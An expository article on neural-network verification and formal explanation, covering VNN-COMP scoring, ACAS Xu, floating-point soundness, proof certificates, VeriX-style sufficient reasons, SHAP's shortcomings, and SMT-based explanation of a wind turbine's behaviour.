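A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, nothing if it runs out of time, and −150 points for a wrong answer. One mistake cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times out of 16. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 instances but got the other one wrong, and finished behind vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no mistakes. NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 sentence-classification instances, but 86 penalties reduced its score on them to zero.

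The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they penalise a tool for a wrong proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove, and got full marks. ACT may well be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. We therefore can't tell from the score whether ACT is unusually good at transformers or unsound on them.

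Benchmarks with known answers help to settle such doubts. One consists of 100 networks, each built from a random 3-SAT formula using the idea behind the NP-completeness proof. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. The four best tools on this benchmark got all 100 right, while SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, received 14 penalties.

#### ACAS Xu nine years later

The competition checks the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. The time limit is 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT solved every instance, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. SuperSimple, which computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of those 139, so splitting is still important even on these small networks.

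The published run times aren't labeled by property, but the pattern of answers fits the order in which Katz and colleagues listed the properties. If the run times follow that order, PyRAT proved property 1 for all 45 networks in less than three seconds each and a little over a minute in total, excluding startup time. Reluplex had needed 110 hours for 41 of them. Faster hardware explains some of the difference, but far from all of it. Property 7, on which Reluplex gave no answer, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

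Few of the 47 counterexamples point to defects. On the same reading, 34 are violations of property 2 of the kind the 2017 team accepted. Another six come from three networks the team left out when it checked properties 3 and 4. These networks apply when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least a minute, so reporting "clear of conflict" again seems sensible.

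### When a proved property fails on the machine

Most of these tools treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, so a property can be true of the function and false of the program. Suppose a network computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + 100{,}000{,}000) - 100{,}000{,}000$$

for $x$ between 0 and 5. In real arithmetic, $y = x$, so a solver can prove that $y$ never exceeds 5. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. For $x = 5$, the computer rounds 100,000,005 up to 100,000,008 and returns 8. For $x = 3$, it rounds down and returns 0.

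Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but a tiny error can violate a property that holds by a tiny margin. In the network with two units, $y$ is exactly 1 when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so any rounding error that raises $y$ there would violate the bound $y \le 1$. Rounding can also make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added, so a graphics processor and an ordinary processor may return slightly different scores for the same input. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, that difference could change the advice.

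Rounding also affects the verifier. SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, but Katz and colleagues found this too slow for the millions of steps Reluplex can need. They used floating-point numbers instead, measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps, and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee correct answers. Reluplex reported that property 2 fails on 35 of 36 networks. If the 2026 instances are in the expected order, the property fails on only 34, and several tools proved that it holds on the other two. Rounding in Reluplex is a plausible cause of the discrepancy, although a small difference in how the two teams encoded the property could also explain it.

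The competition's organisers have to decide which arithmetic counts when tools disagree. Until 2026, they accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. For example, the claim that $y \le 1$ in the small network is true, but someone could have submitted $a = 1.00005$ and $b = 0$ as a counterexample. This input gives $y = 1.00005$, but $a$ lies outside the permitted range. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could both count as correct under this rule.

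Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check the output.

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof gets the penalty.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof.

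In the example with 100 million, a tool that proved $y \le 5$ would lose 150 points even though its proof would be mathematically correct, because the input 5 is permitted and the reference program should return 8. The penalty is still reasonable, since an aircraft would run the program, not the mathematical function. However, the rule only makes the verdict reproducible. Another computer may round differently, and Ladner and colleagues point out that the verdict in borderline cases depends on the implementation.

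An engineer who needs a guarantee for the aircraft has three options. The first is to work out the largest rounding error that the aircraft's computer could make and prove the property with a larger margin. The second is to use a verifier that rounds its bounds outwards at each step, so that they also cover rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for graphics processors. The third is to verify the code that computes the network, as soid does for its small programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code for testing such tools, from single functions to whole networks, with correct answers known by construction or from exhaustive testing.

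### Proofs that another program can check

An engineer who cannot check a proof has to trust the verifier, which may have bugs. An early version of the tool Agate received 955 penalties in 2026, partly because a late bug garbled its counterexamples. Another tool, Vibecheck, received none in the main track, but an AI system wrote most of it in two months, and a good score does not prove that a tool is correct.

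As with other solvers, the remedy is a certificate that a simpler program can check. For linear constraints, such certificates follow from Farkas's lemma, a theorem which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, they can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added up to get an obvious contradiction. For example, a solver might rule out $y \ge 1.5$ for the small network used earlier. In the case $a \ge b$, the constraints include $y = a - b$, $a \le 1$ and $b \ge 0$. Adding them up gives $y \le 1$, which together with $y \ge 1.5$ yields $1.5 \le 1$. The certificate lists the multipliers, here all equal to 1, and the checker only has to do the sum. The case $a < b$ needs a second sum of the same kind.

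Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce such certificates. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for them in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. They also hope that people who use proof assistants will be able to use neural network verifiers with them, as many already do with SMT solvers.

The difficulty is that certificates can be long, because they need a separate sum for every case that the verifier closed. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 for 41 networks. VNN-COMP does not require certificates yet, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal. Checking a certificate with exact fractions would rule out rounding errors in the verifier. The proof would still be about real numbers, so it would not cover rounding on board the aircraft.

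### From the network to the encounter

Even a proof of property 3 would give very little assurance that the aircraft will avoid a collision. The property covers two aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. An aircraft that began a strong turn immediately would move only about 22 feet to the side in that time. The proof rules out an absurd advisory, but a safe system would have acted much earlier.

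The proof also assumes that the five inputs are accurate. An engineer can allow for small sensor errors by widening the region of inputs that the property covers, but not for an intruder that the sensors miss altogether. The proof does not show that the software selects the right one of the 45 networks, or that the autopilot or remote pilot follows the advice. Because the engineers trained the networks to imitate a table, a network that does so accurately also reproduces any mistakes in the table.

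A benchmark for classifying sentences has a similar gap. A large language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The competition's tools verify only the small network. They can prove that it gives the same classification to every list whose numbers fall within certain ranges, but not that every rewording of a dangerous question produces such a list.

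To prove that two aircraft will not collide, a verifier has to follow the whole loop, in which the network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, the inputs change, and the next network issues another advisory. Closed-loop verification starts with a set of possible positions and speeds. It computes which advisories the network could give for any of them, uses equations of motion to enclose all the positions the aircraft could reach by the next decision, and repeats the process. If none of these sets contains a collision, none can happen within the period covered, provided that the equations are right. But each enclosure is a little larger than necessary, and the excess grows with each step. After many steps, the set may include collisions that could never occur, and the tool can then no longer prove that the aircraft will not collide.

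In *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, Sasaki and colleagues report on a separate 2026 competition for this kind of problem, which they describe as complementary to VNN-COMP. Some questions about the closed loop can also be posed as questions about a single network. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for example, concerns a controller for a quadrotor drone. To show that the controller is stable, a tool must prove that a quantity keeps falling as the drone moves, as the energy of a ball does while it settles at the bottom of a bowl. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 instances. But to avoid equations with sines and cosines, the designers had replaced the drone's laws of motion with a second small neural network that approximates them. The proofs therefore apply to a drone that moves as this second network predicts, and someone still has to establish how far a real drone's motion differs from those predictions.

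## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft: which inputs were enough for the decision

A camera on the right wing of a taxiing aircraft takes pictures of the taxiway. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the rest to a grey image of 27 by 54 pixels. A small neural network then estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller uses the estimate to steer. In one picture, the aircraft was 3.94 metres from the line and the network estimated 3.91.

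A verifier like those used on ACAS Xu could prove that small changes to the picture leave the estimate close to 3.91, or find a change that moves it. An engineer still wouldn't know from either result whether the estimate depends on the painted line or, for example, on a shadow that often lay beside the line in the training pictures. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a tool that calls a verifier many times to find a set of pixels that were enough to determine the estimate.

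### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of inputs that, held at their actual values, keeps the decision the same under all permitted changes to the other inputs. Much of the literature calls this an "abductive explanation". Under the braking rule from the first section, the car brakes if and only if there is an obstacle and either the car is going fast or the road is wet. When all three facts are true, the decision to brake has two sufficient reasons, {obstacle, fast} and {obstacle, wet}. The obstacle alone is not enough, because a slow car on a dry road does not brake.

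A sufficient reason is a kind of unsatisfiable core. If the solver assumes the rule and "the car does not brake", and the engineer labels only the three logged facts, each minimal core is a sufficient reason for braking.

A contrastive reason is a minimal set of inputs that could change the decision if they changed and the rest stayed the same. The contrastive reasons here are {obstacle} and {fast, wet}. Speed and road condition are in the same set because the car still brakes if only one of them changes. Unlike the counterfactuals in the diabetes case, a contrastive reason lists which inputs to change but not their new values.

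Every sufficient reason shares at least one input with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, all the inputs in some contrastive reason would be free to change, which could alter the decision. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive reason, and vice versa. Computer scientists call this hitting-set duality. For example, a set that overlaps with both {obstacle} and {fast, wet} must contain obstacle and either fast or wet.

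A solver can use the duality to find the smallest sufficient reason. It collects some contrastive reasons, computes the smallest set that overlaps with all of them, and checks whether that set is enough. If it isn't, the solver uses the counterexample to find another contrastive reason and tries again. The first set that passes is as small as possible, because every sufficient reason must overlap with all the contrastive reasons collected. Wu and colleagues consider such methods too computationally demanding for images. VeriX therefore looks for a set from which no single pixel can be dropped, though a different set might be smaller.

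### What "enough" means for a picture

In the braking rule, the inputs outside the reason can take any value. If the other pixels of a picture could take any value from black to white, the network might need most of the picture to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues therefore let each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$, which for the taxiing pictures is 5 percent. They also let the estimate move by a small tolerance, $\delta$. Let $x$ be the original picture, $f(x)$ the estimate, $A$ the pixels held fixed and $B$ the rest. The pixels in $A$ are enough if, for every picture $x'$,

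$$x'_A = x_A \ \text{ and } \ |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } j \in B \quad\Rightarrow\quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta.$$

For a network that sorts pictures into classes, the requirement is that the class stays the same.

The explanation depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. For one handwritten 0, no change of up to 1 percent per pixel could alter the class, so the explanation was empty. At 5 percent some pixels had to stay fixed, and at 100 percent many more did. A reader can't interpret the highlighted pixels without knowing $\varepsilon$. If the explanation is an estimate, the reader also needs $\delta$, and the paper does not give the value used for the taxiing pictures.

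### Deleting inputs one at a time

VeriX finds its explanations with a deletion algorithm, which starts with every input held fixed and tries to free them one after another. On the braking rule it makes three calls to the solver:

1. Free the obstacle. Without an obstacle the car would not brake, so the obstacle has to be held.
2. Free the speed. With an obstacle on a wet road the car brakes at any speed, so the speed stays free.
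3. Free the road as well. A slow car on a dry road would not brake, so the wet road has to be held.

The result is {obstacle, wet}. If the algorithm had tried the road before the speed, the result would have been {obstacle, fast}. The third step also shows why each check must include the inputs that are already free. Speed and road can each vary alone without changing the decision, but varying both together can change it.

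One pass through the inputs is enough. The set of freed inputs only grows as the checks proceed, so an input that failed its check early would fail again at the end.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an image of nine pixels, checked in order from 1 to 9. The checks fail for pixels 4, 5 and 8 and succeed for the rest, so after nine calls the explanation is {4, 5, 8}. Each failed check also produces a counterexample, a version of the image that gets a different output when only that pixel and the pixels already free are changed.

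A taxiway picture has 1,458 pixels, so its explanation takes 1,458 calls. The time per call depends on the network. Wu and colleagues trained three more networks on the taxiing pictures and allowed changes of 3 percent. An explanation took about two minutes for a network with 20 hidden units, six and a half minutes for one with 60, and almost two and a half hours for a small convolutional network.

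If the verifier can't settle a check in time, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation. The explanation is still enough for the decision, but it may include unnecessary pixels. Wu and colleagues measured this effect on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using a verifier that only computes bounds and never splits into cases. The average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds, and the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

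The order in which VeriX tries the pixels also affects the size of the explanation. By default, it measures how much changing each pixel alone affects the network's confidence, then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. When it tried them in random order instead, the explanations of digits had 294 pixels rather than 181.

### What the taxiing pictures showed

The explanations for the taxiing pictures include much of the centreline, the outline of a more distant line and, in some pictures, a patch of empty tarmac at the bottom. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network's decision depends on where the line is absent as well as where it is present. They also found that explaining a handwritten 2 required some black background pixels to rule out a 0 or a 3. A person explaining the same digit would probably point only to the white strokes.

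They also conclude that modest changes, such as in brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing. This does not follow, because the guarantee holds only while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a cloud would darken those pixels too. A minimal explanation that contains any pixels is evidence of the opposite. Unless the verifier ran out of time, it found a counterexample for each of those pixels: a picture that differs from the original by at most 5 percent everywhere, but whose estimate is off by more than the tolerance.

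An explanation also doesn't show that the estimate is right. The network's average error on test pictures was 0.82 metres, and VeriX explains bad estimates in the same way as good ones. After an incident, if the explanation for a bad estimate covered a tyre mark but not the painted line, that could help an investigator decide where to look next.

### Fewer and cheaper calls

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced a successor, VeriX+, which tries to free many pixels with one solver call. If a batch fails, VeriX+ splits it in half and tries again. This saves calls when most pixels are irrelevant but adds calls when most batches fail.

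De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) measured both effects in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. For a network with 20 hidden units that reads digits, checking pixels one by one took 183 seconds per image and checking them in batches took 65. On their largest digit network, checking pixels one by one was faster. Their own algorithm, FaVeX, switches between the two methods and reuses the case splits from earlier calls. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the picture that came closest to changing the class last time and varies only the newly freed pixels. FaVeX took 21 seconds on the small digit network. On a traffic-sign network with 100 hidden units, it took 30 seconds, compared with 477 for batches.

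With the larger networks, timeouts could make an explanation uninformative, which was a worse problem than speed. One network had about 230,000 ReLU units, and the verifier had 60 seconds per call. After four hours per image, the explanation of a digit contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, but the verifier had not found a counterexample for any of them. Every pixel was included because a call had timed out, so the explanation reflected the verifier's limits and revealed little about the network. De Palma and colleagues call such explanations too large to be meaningful.

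A proposed method sorts the pixels into three groups: those proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and those the verifier could not settle. Later checks allow the unsettled pixels to vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same network, the last two groups contained 457 pixels in total, 207 of them with a counterexample, and the time fell to 74 minutes. These figures are averages over only three images.

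#### Freeing pixels as a budget

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free whole sets of pixels without choosing an order first. They use linear bounds like those that α,β-CROWN computes. For each rival class, the bounds give a margin by which the correct class leads, and for each pixel the largest part of that margin its permitted changes could use up. If the total for a set of pixels stays within every margin, the whole set can safely vary at once. One of their examples has two rival classes and three pixels, here called a, b and c:

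| Pixel | Cost against the first rival (margin 10) | Cost against the second rival (margin 20) | Largest share of a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| b | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME first frees pixel c, which has the smallest share, and then a. Together they use 5 of the first margin and 11 of the second. Pixel b would raise the first total to 12, so it has to stay fixed. Finding the largest set that fits within the margins is NP-hard when there are several rivals, but this simple rule came within nine pixels of the best result on average. FAME then computes tighter bounds by letting only a few more pixels change at once, and repeats the process. Because the bounds are approximate, some unneeded pixels may remain, and VeriX+ can remove them.

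| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller, but for the third network they are larger.

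They also explained the decisions of a small residual network, a deeper design in which some connections skip layers. The network classifies 1,024-pixel colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory, while FAME took about 32 minutes per photograph. The paper reports that FAME freed an average of 476 pixels after its main stage but only 241 at the end. These figures conflict, because the last stage can only free more pixels. The explanation covered about half or about three quarters of the photograph, depending on which figure is right, and FAME could not show that all of those pixels were necessary.

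### Explanations that relate inputs to one another

A sufficient reason holds each of its inputs at one exact value. If a network rates a patient's risk of a heart attack as high and the reason includes an age of 61, that reason does not apply to someone aged 62. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) allows any formula over the inputs as an explanation, as long as the network gives the same class to every input that satisfies it. For the braking rule, $O \land (F \lor W)$ would cover both sufficient reasons.

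These formulas come from Craig interpolation. The solver first proves that the logged inputs contradict the claim that the network returns a different class. An algorithm then extracts a formula, called an interpolant, from the proof. The logged inputs imply the interpolant, and it mentions only variables that both sides share, which here are the network's inputs. It explains the decision because it also contradicts the claim, which means that any inputs satisfying it get the same class.

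This takes one solver call, however many inputs there are. For a heart-attack network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units, it took 0.04 seconds, while finding a sufficient reason took 13 calls and 0.08 seconds. Some of the formulas express a relation between age and cholesterol, which a list of fixed inputs cannot do.

These formulas are much harder to read, though. Those for the heart-attack network contained 51 inequalities on average, compared with 8 conditions for a sufficient reason. Labbaf and colleagues could reduce them to about six inequalities, but this took 8 seconds. For handwritten digits, the formulas that loosened any input had at least 209 inequalities, and attempts to simplify them timed out. The method also slowed down more than VeriX did as the networks got deeper, because the solver had no techniques specific to neural networks.

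Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) address the problem of depth in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. Each ReLU unit has two cases, and the logged input determines which one applies. One version of their method gives the solver the applicable cases as first guesses, which the solver may revise. Another version fixes every unit in its case, so the solver has hardly anything left to guess. It then adds the conditions for those cases to the explanation, so that the explanation covers only inputs for which the simplification is correct.

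The earlier method timed out on every dataset by four layers. The new versions handled much deeper networks, in tests that went up to 14 layers for images and 8 for medical data. On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, fixing the units made the explanations broader, though it might be expected to make them narrower. Every explanation found with first guesses lay inside the one found with fixed units. Kolárik and colleagues think this is because interpolation generalises more easily from the simpler problem.

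Their formulas can take up megabytes. They reply that other software can, within seconds, turn a formula into something visible, such as a digit with each pixel darkened as far as the formula allows. But that image shows an engineer only one of the very many examples the formula permits, and the engineer still can't read the formula itself.

### Resilience to one particular mistake

VeriX treats all wrong answers alike, but reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign is much worse than reading it as a no-passing sign. ViTaX, the tool presented in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), lets the user specify the dangerous mistake. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score of that wrong class. Starting from the top of the ranking, it then searches for the longest run of pixels that can all change by up to $\varepsilon$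 without making the network read the stop sign as a 60 km/h sign.

On traffic signs, ViTaX returned 31 pixels on average in 47 seconds, against 765 pixels in 26 minutes for VeriX. Wang and colleagues present the smaller number as an advantage, but the two methods guarantee different things. VeriX holds its chosen pixels fixed and lets the others vary, so a small set means that most of the picture can change safely. ViTaX does the reverse, so a small set means that its guarantee covers changes to very little of the picture. The 31 pixels are therefore not a sufficient reason for the decision, and are more useful as a warning about where this particular mistake is easiest to cause.

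### Feature attribution

Most engineers who want to explain a network use feature attribution rather than either of these kinds of tool. It gives each input a score for its influence on the decision. LIME changes the input at random many times, runs the network on each version, fits a weighted sum to the results and uses the weights as the scores. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. It scores each input by how much the expected output changes when that input is revealed, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time. Practical versions of SHAP estimate these averages from samples. Both methods can treat the network as a black box.

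These methods are fast. In the experiments with VeriX, LIME took 9 seconds per handwritten digit and VeriX took 175, but LIME's explanations were larger, at 433 pixels against 181. Anchors, a related method, looks for parts of an image that preserve the class with high probability. It took about 13 seconds and returned 495 pixels.

Their results come with no guarantee. Wu and colleagues imagine a dermatology program that gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions and different skin tones, but whose explanation mentions only the lesions and so hides the bias. A sufficient reason computed over a range that includes different skin tones would have to list skin tone.

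It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. Wu and colleagues kept the pixels chosen by Anchors and replaced the rest of the image with other images, 1,000 times per explanation. The class stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. They list VeriX at 100 percent, but that figure comes from its proof, which covers only changes of up to 5 percent per pixel for digits and 0.5 percent for signs, so the comparison is unfair to Anchors. Wang and colleagues compared several methods by replacing the pixels outside each explanation with pixels from images of one particular wrong class and counting how often the network avoided that class. VeriX scored 99 percent on digits and 93 percent on signs, while a version of LIME adapted for the purpose scored 93 and 60 percent, but VeriX held 11 to 16 times as many pixels fixed, which would raise any method's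 score.

#### When an irrelevant input gets the higher score

Xuanxiang Huang and Marques-Silva, who also helped compare formal counterfactuals with Wachter's, have made a more basic criticism of SHAP. They built classifiers for which SHAP ranks an input that appears in no sufficient reason above one that does, even when it computes every average exactly.

A made-up program that sets an aircraft's taxiing speed shows how this can happen. If the pilot has switched to manual, the speed is 15 knots whatever the camera detects. Otherwise it is 20 knots if the taxiway is clear and 0 if it is blocked. Suppose the manual switch is on and the taxiway is clear. The only sufficient reason for 15 knots is {manual}, and the state of the taxiway is irrelevant. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the expected speeds are:

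| What is known | Expected speed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 knots |
| Manual is on | 15 knots |
| Taxiway is clear | 17.5 knots |
| Both | 15 knots |

Revealing the switch first raises the expected speed by 2.5 knots, and revealing it second lowers the expected speed by 2.5 knots, so its SHAP score is the average, 0. Revealing the clear taxiway first raises the expected speed by 5 knots, and revealing it second has no effect, so its score is 2.5. SHAP therefore assigns all the credit to the clear taxiway, even though that input made no difference.

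SHAP scores measure how each input moves the expected output away from the average. Learning that the taxiway is clear does raise the expected speed for someone who doesn't know about the switch, so a defender of SHAP can fairly say that the mathematics is correct and that readers are wrong to take the scores as showing what the decision depended on. But that is usually what an accident investigator wants to know.

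Corrected scores still average over all orders, as SHAP does, but they average a different quantity. One option is to replace the expected output with 1 if the revealed inputs are enough to fix the decision and 0 otherwise. The manual switch then scores 1 and the taxiway 0. In the braking rule with all three facts true, the obstacle scores 2/3 and the speed and the road 1/6 each. An input that appears in no sufficient reason always scores 0. The disadvantage is that these scores take a lot of computation, because they require checking whether many different sets of inputs are enough, and for a neural network each check is a call to a verifier.

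### Many correct explanations

The order of deletion determines which sufficient reason is found, so whoever chooses the order can influence the explanation, just as lawyers could by choosing the scenarios for soid.

For images, the order in which pixels are checked can greatly change the size of an explanation. De Palma and colleagues explained the same traffic-sign network using several orders. VeriX's original order gave explanations of 737 pixels on average, and their own gave 352, with the same guarantee. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to find out. Wu and colleagues suggest using size as a rough measure of how trustworthy an explanation is, but a longer explanation is no less true than a short one, only harder to read.

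Duality partly solves this problem. If changing one input alone can alter the decision, as with the obstacle, that input is a contrastive reason by itself and belongs to every sufficient reason. An engineer can find all such inputs by varying each one while holding the others fixed, and the order of testing doesn't affect the result. But in a picture, a 5 percent change to a single pixel will rarely alter the decision, so there may be no such inputs.

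A further weakness is that each pixel may vary independently of its neighbours, so most of the permitted pictures look like the original with faint static. The verifier may count a pixel as necessary because of a pattern of static that no camera would record. Rain, a shadow or worn paint can change whole areas by far more than 5 percent, and the guarantee doesn't cover such changes. A smaller $\varepsilon$ removes some of the unrealistic pictures but doesn't add any realistic ones. Removing whole objects and re-running the system, as researchers did with a neural-network-controlled car on an obstacle track, avoids the static but provides no proof.

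Even a short explanation over a realistic range might not help anyone, because proving that certain pixels were enough for the network doesn't show that people learn anything from seeing them. The experiments with VeriX, FaVeX and FAME measured size, run time and robustness, and had no human participants. A useful study would show engineers a set of explanations, have them predict how the estimate changes when the centreline is worn or partly covered, and compare their predictions with those of engineers who had seen LIME's scores or only the pictures. Wu and colleagues judge many of their explanations by whether they match intuition. That standard favours explanations that confirm what the engineer already believed, while an investigator most needs the ones that show the network relying on something it shouldn't.

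## A wind turbine that disobeys an order: finding the assumptions that conflict

The control software of a wind park orders a turbine into normal operation, but the wind is very strong and the turbine adjusts its blades instead. The park's operator wants to know why the turbine didn't do what the software predicted. A sufficient reason, like the pixels in the taxiing case, would only list the inputs that fixed the turbine's decision. To answer the operator, an engineer has to encode the software's prediction as well as the turbine. Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026) encode both in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* and use an SMT solver to find the assumptions that make the two conflict.

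### Two pictures of one turbine

The park's model of the turbine has only three states: shutdown, reduced speed and normal operation. The turbine's own model also includes acceleration, blade adjustment and several others. Both models are Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has finite sets of states, inputs and outputs, and one of its states is the initial state. For each combination of state and input, a transition function $\delta$ gives the next state and an output function $\lambda$ gives the output.

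The machines can be incomplete. Whatever an engineer leaves out of them can be added as an assumption, a restriction on the inputs and outputs over time. For example, one assumption is that the wind speed exceeds 100 m/s. (That is about four times the speed at which real turbines usually shut down, but the logic would be the same with a realistic number.)

### Unrolling a machine over k steps

A machine can run forever, but the solver needs a finite formula. Bounded model checking provides one by fixing a number of steps, $k$, and giving each step its own copy of the variables. If $q_i$ is the state after $i$ steps and $\sigma_i$ the input at that point, the unrolled machine is

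$$[M]_k = (q_0 \text{ is the initial state}) \land \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} \big(q_{i+1} = \delta(q_i, \sigma_i)\big).$$

Consider a much simpler turbine than the one in the paper. It starts in shutdown, spends one step accelerating and then enters normal operation, unless an internal signal $a$ sends it to blade adjustment. Over two steps, with a constant order for normal operation, this becomes

$$q_0 = \text{shutdown} \land q_1 = \text{accelerating} \land (a \to q_2 = \text{blades}) \land (\lnot a \to q_2 = \text{normal}).$$

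In the park's picture, the turbine goes straight from shutdown to normal operation and stays there, so $p_2 = \text{normal}$. The engineer now requires both pictures to end in the same state, $p_2 = q_2$, and adds the assumptions $w > 100$ and $w > 100 \to a$, where $w$ is the wind speed. These assumptions turn on the signal $a$, which sends the turbine to blade adjustment instead of normal operation, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

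The engineer has to choose a $k$ that gives the turbine enough steps to start up. After one step this turbine is still accelerating in any weather, while the park's picture already shows it in normal operation. Alkhiyami and colleagues write that they always look for the smallest $k$ that produces a mismatch, but here that would be $k = 1$, and the mismatch would have nothing to do with the wind.

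Bounded model checking was invented to find bugs. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) illustrates it with a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts, but which a bug fills with ones instead of zeros. The solver looks for a two-step run in which the register is never empty and the last state leads back to an earlier one, so that the run can repeat forever. It finds a counterexample by setting every bit to 1, since a full register stays full. If the solver finds no counterexample, the engineer raises the number of steps, $k$, and tries again. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) acknowledges that in most realistic cases this can't prove that no bug exists, because a longer run might still contain one.

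With the turbine, the solver's answers have the opposite meaning. A satisfying assignment shows that the two pictures can agree after $k$ steps, and an unsatisfiable formula needs an explanation. That explanation covers only those $k$ steps, so the turbine may still follow the order if the wind drops later.

### Removing assumptions until the pictures agree

The solver may not give up the hard assumptions. It may give up the soft ones, and the explanation can contain only these.

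| Source | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Park | The park keeps ordering normal operation | hard |
| Link between them | The turbine is in only one of the three outward states at a time | hard |
| Link between them | If the park orders normal operation, the turbine must be in normal operation | hard |
| Turbine | The wind speed exceeds 100 m/s | soft |
| Turbine | The battery is above 10 percent | soft |
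| Turbine | If the wind speed exceeds the threshold, the turbine must adjust its blades | soft |
| Turbine | If the battery falls below its threshold, the turbine switches to reduced speed | soft |

Each soft assumption can have a weight. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The solver checks the two unrolled machines together with all the assumptions. If they are satisfiable, the algorithm stops.
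2. Otherwise, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, and the algorithm picks out the soft assumptions in it.
3. The algorithm removes the one with the highest weight, adds it to the explanation and goes back to the first step.

For the turbine, the explanation is that the wind speed exceeds the threshold. Removing this assumption lets the solver choose any wind speed, and it finds one at which the turbine can follow the order. In soid's terms, this shows that the turbine "might" have obeyed at a different wind speed, not that it "would" have.

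The pseudocode has no exit condition for a conflict that involves only the machines and the hard assumptions. If the turbine could not reach normal operation within $k$ steps in any weather, the core might contain no soft assumption, and the algorithm would repeat the same check forever. The algorithm also can't return the explanation that the order was unreasonable, because the park's order and the requirement to follow it are both hard.

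The core printed for the turbine contains an error. It lists the order, the requirement to follow it and the rule about adjusting the blades, but not the high wind, which the algorithm then removes as the explanation. The algorithm can remove only assumptions that are in the core, and if the three printed assumptions contradicted one another by themselves, removing the wind would not resolve the conflict. The wind speed is probably missing from the printed list, since the core in the paper's other example includes both the fact and the rule. The code is public, in *Reproducing the Experiments of Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior* (2026), so readers can run it to check.

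### The pedestrian or the rule

In the other example, a traffic controller orders two self-driving vehicles, one behind the other, to proceed. The front vehicle detects a pedestrian and brakes. The vehicles have ten soft assumptions between them, about pedestrians, lanes, road friction and batteries. The core leaves out most of these. It contains the order, the requirement that both vehicles proceed, the detected pedestrian and the rule that a vehicle must stop for a pedestrian. The algorithm returns "pedestrian detected".

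This explains why the vehicles did not *both* proceed. If a controller asked only about the rear vehicle, the core would need one more assumption, the hard rule that the rear vehicle stops if the front one does. The algorithm reports only soft assumptions, so it would again give the pedestrian as the explanation, and the controller would not learn how a pedestrian in front of one vehicle had stopped the other.

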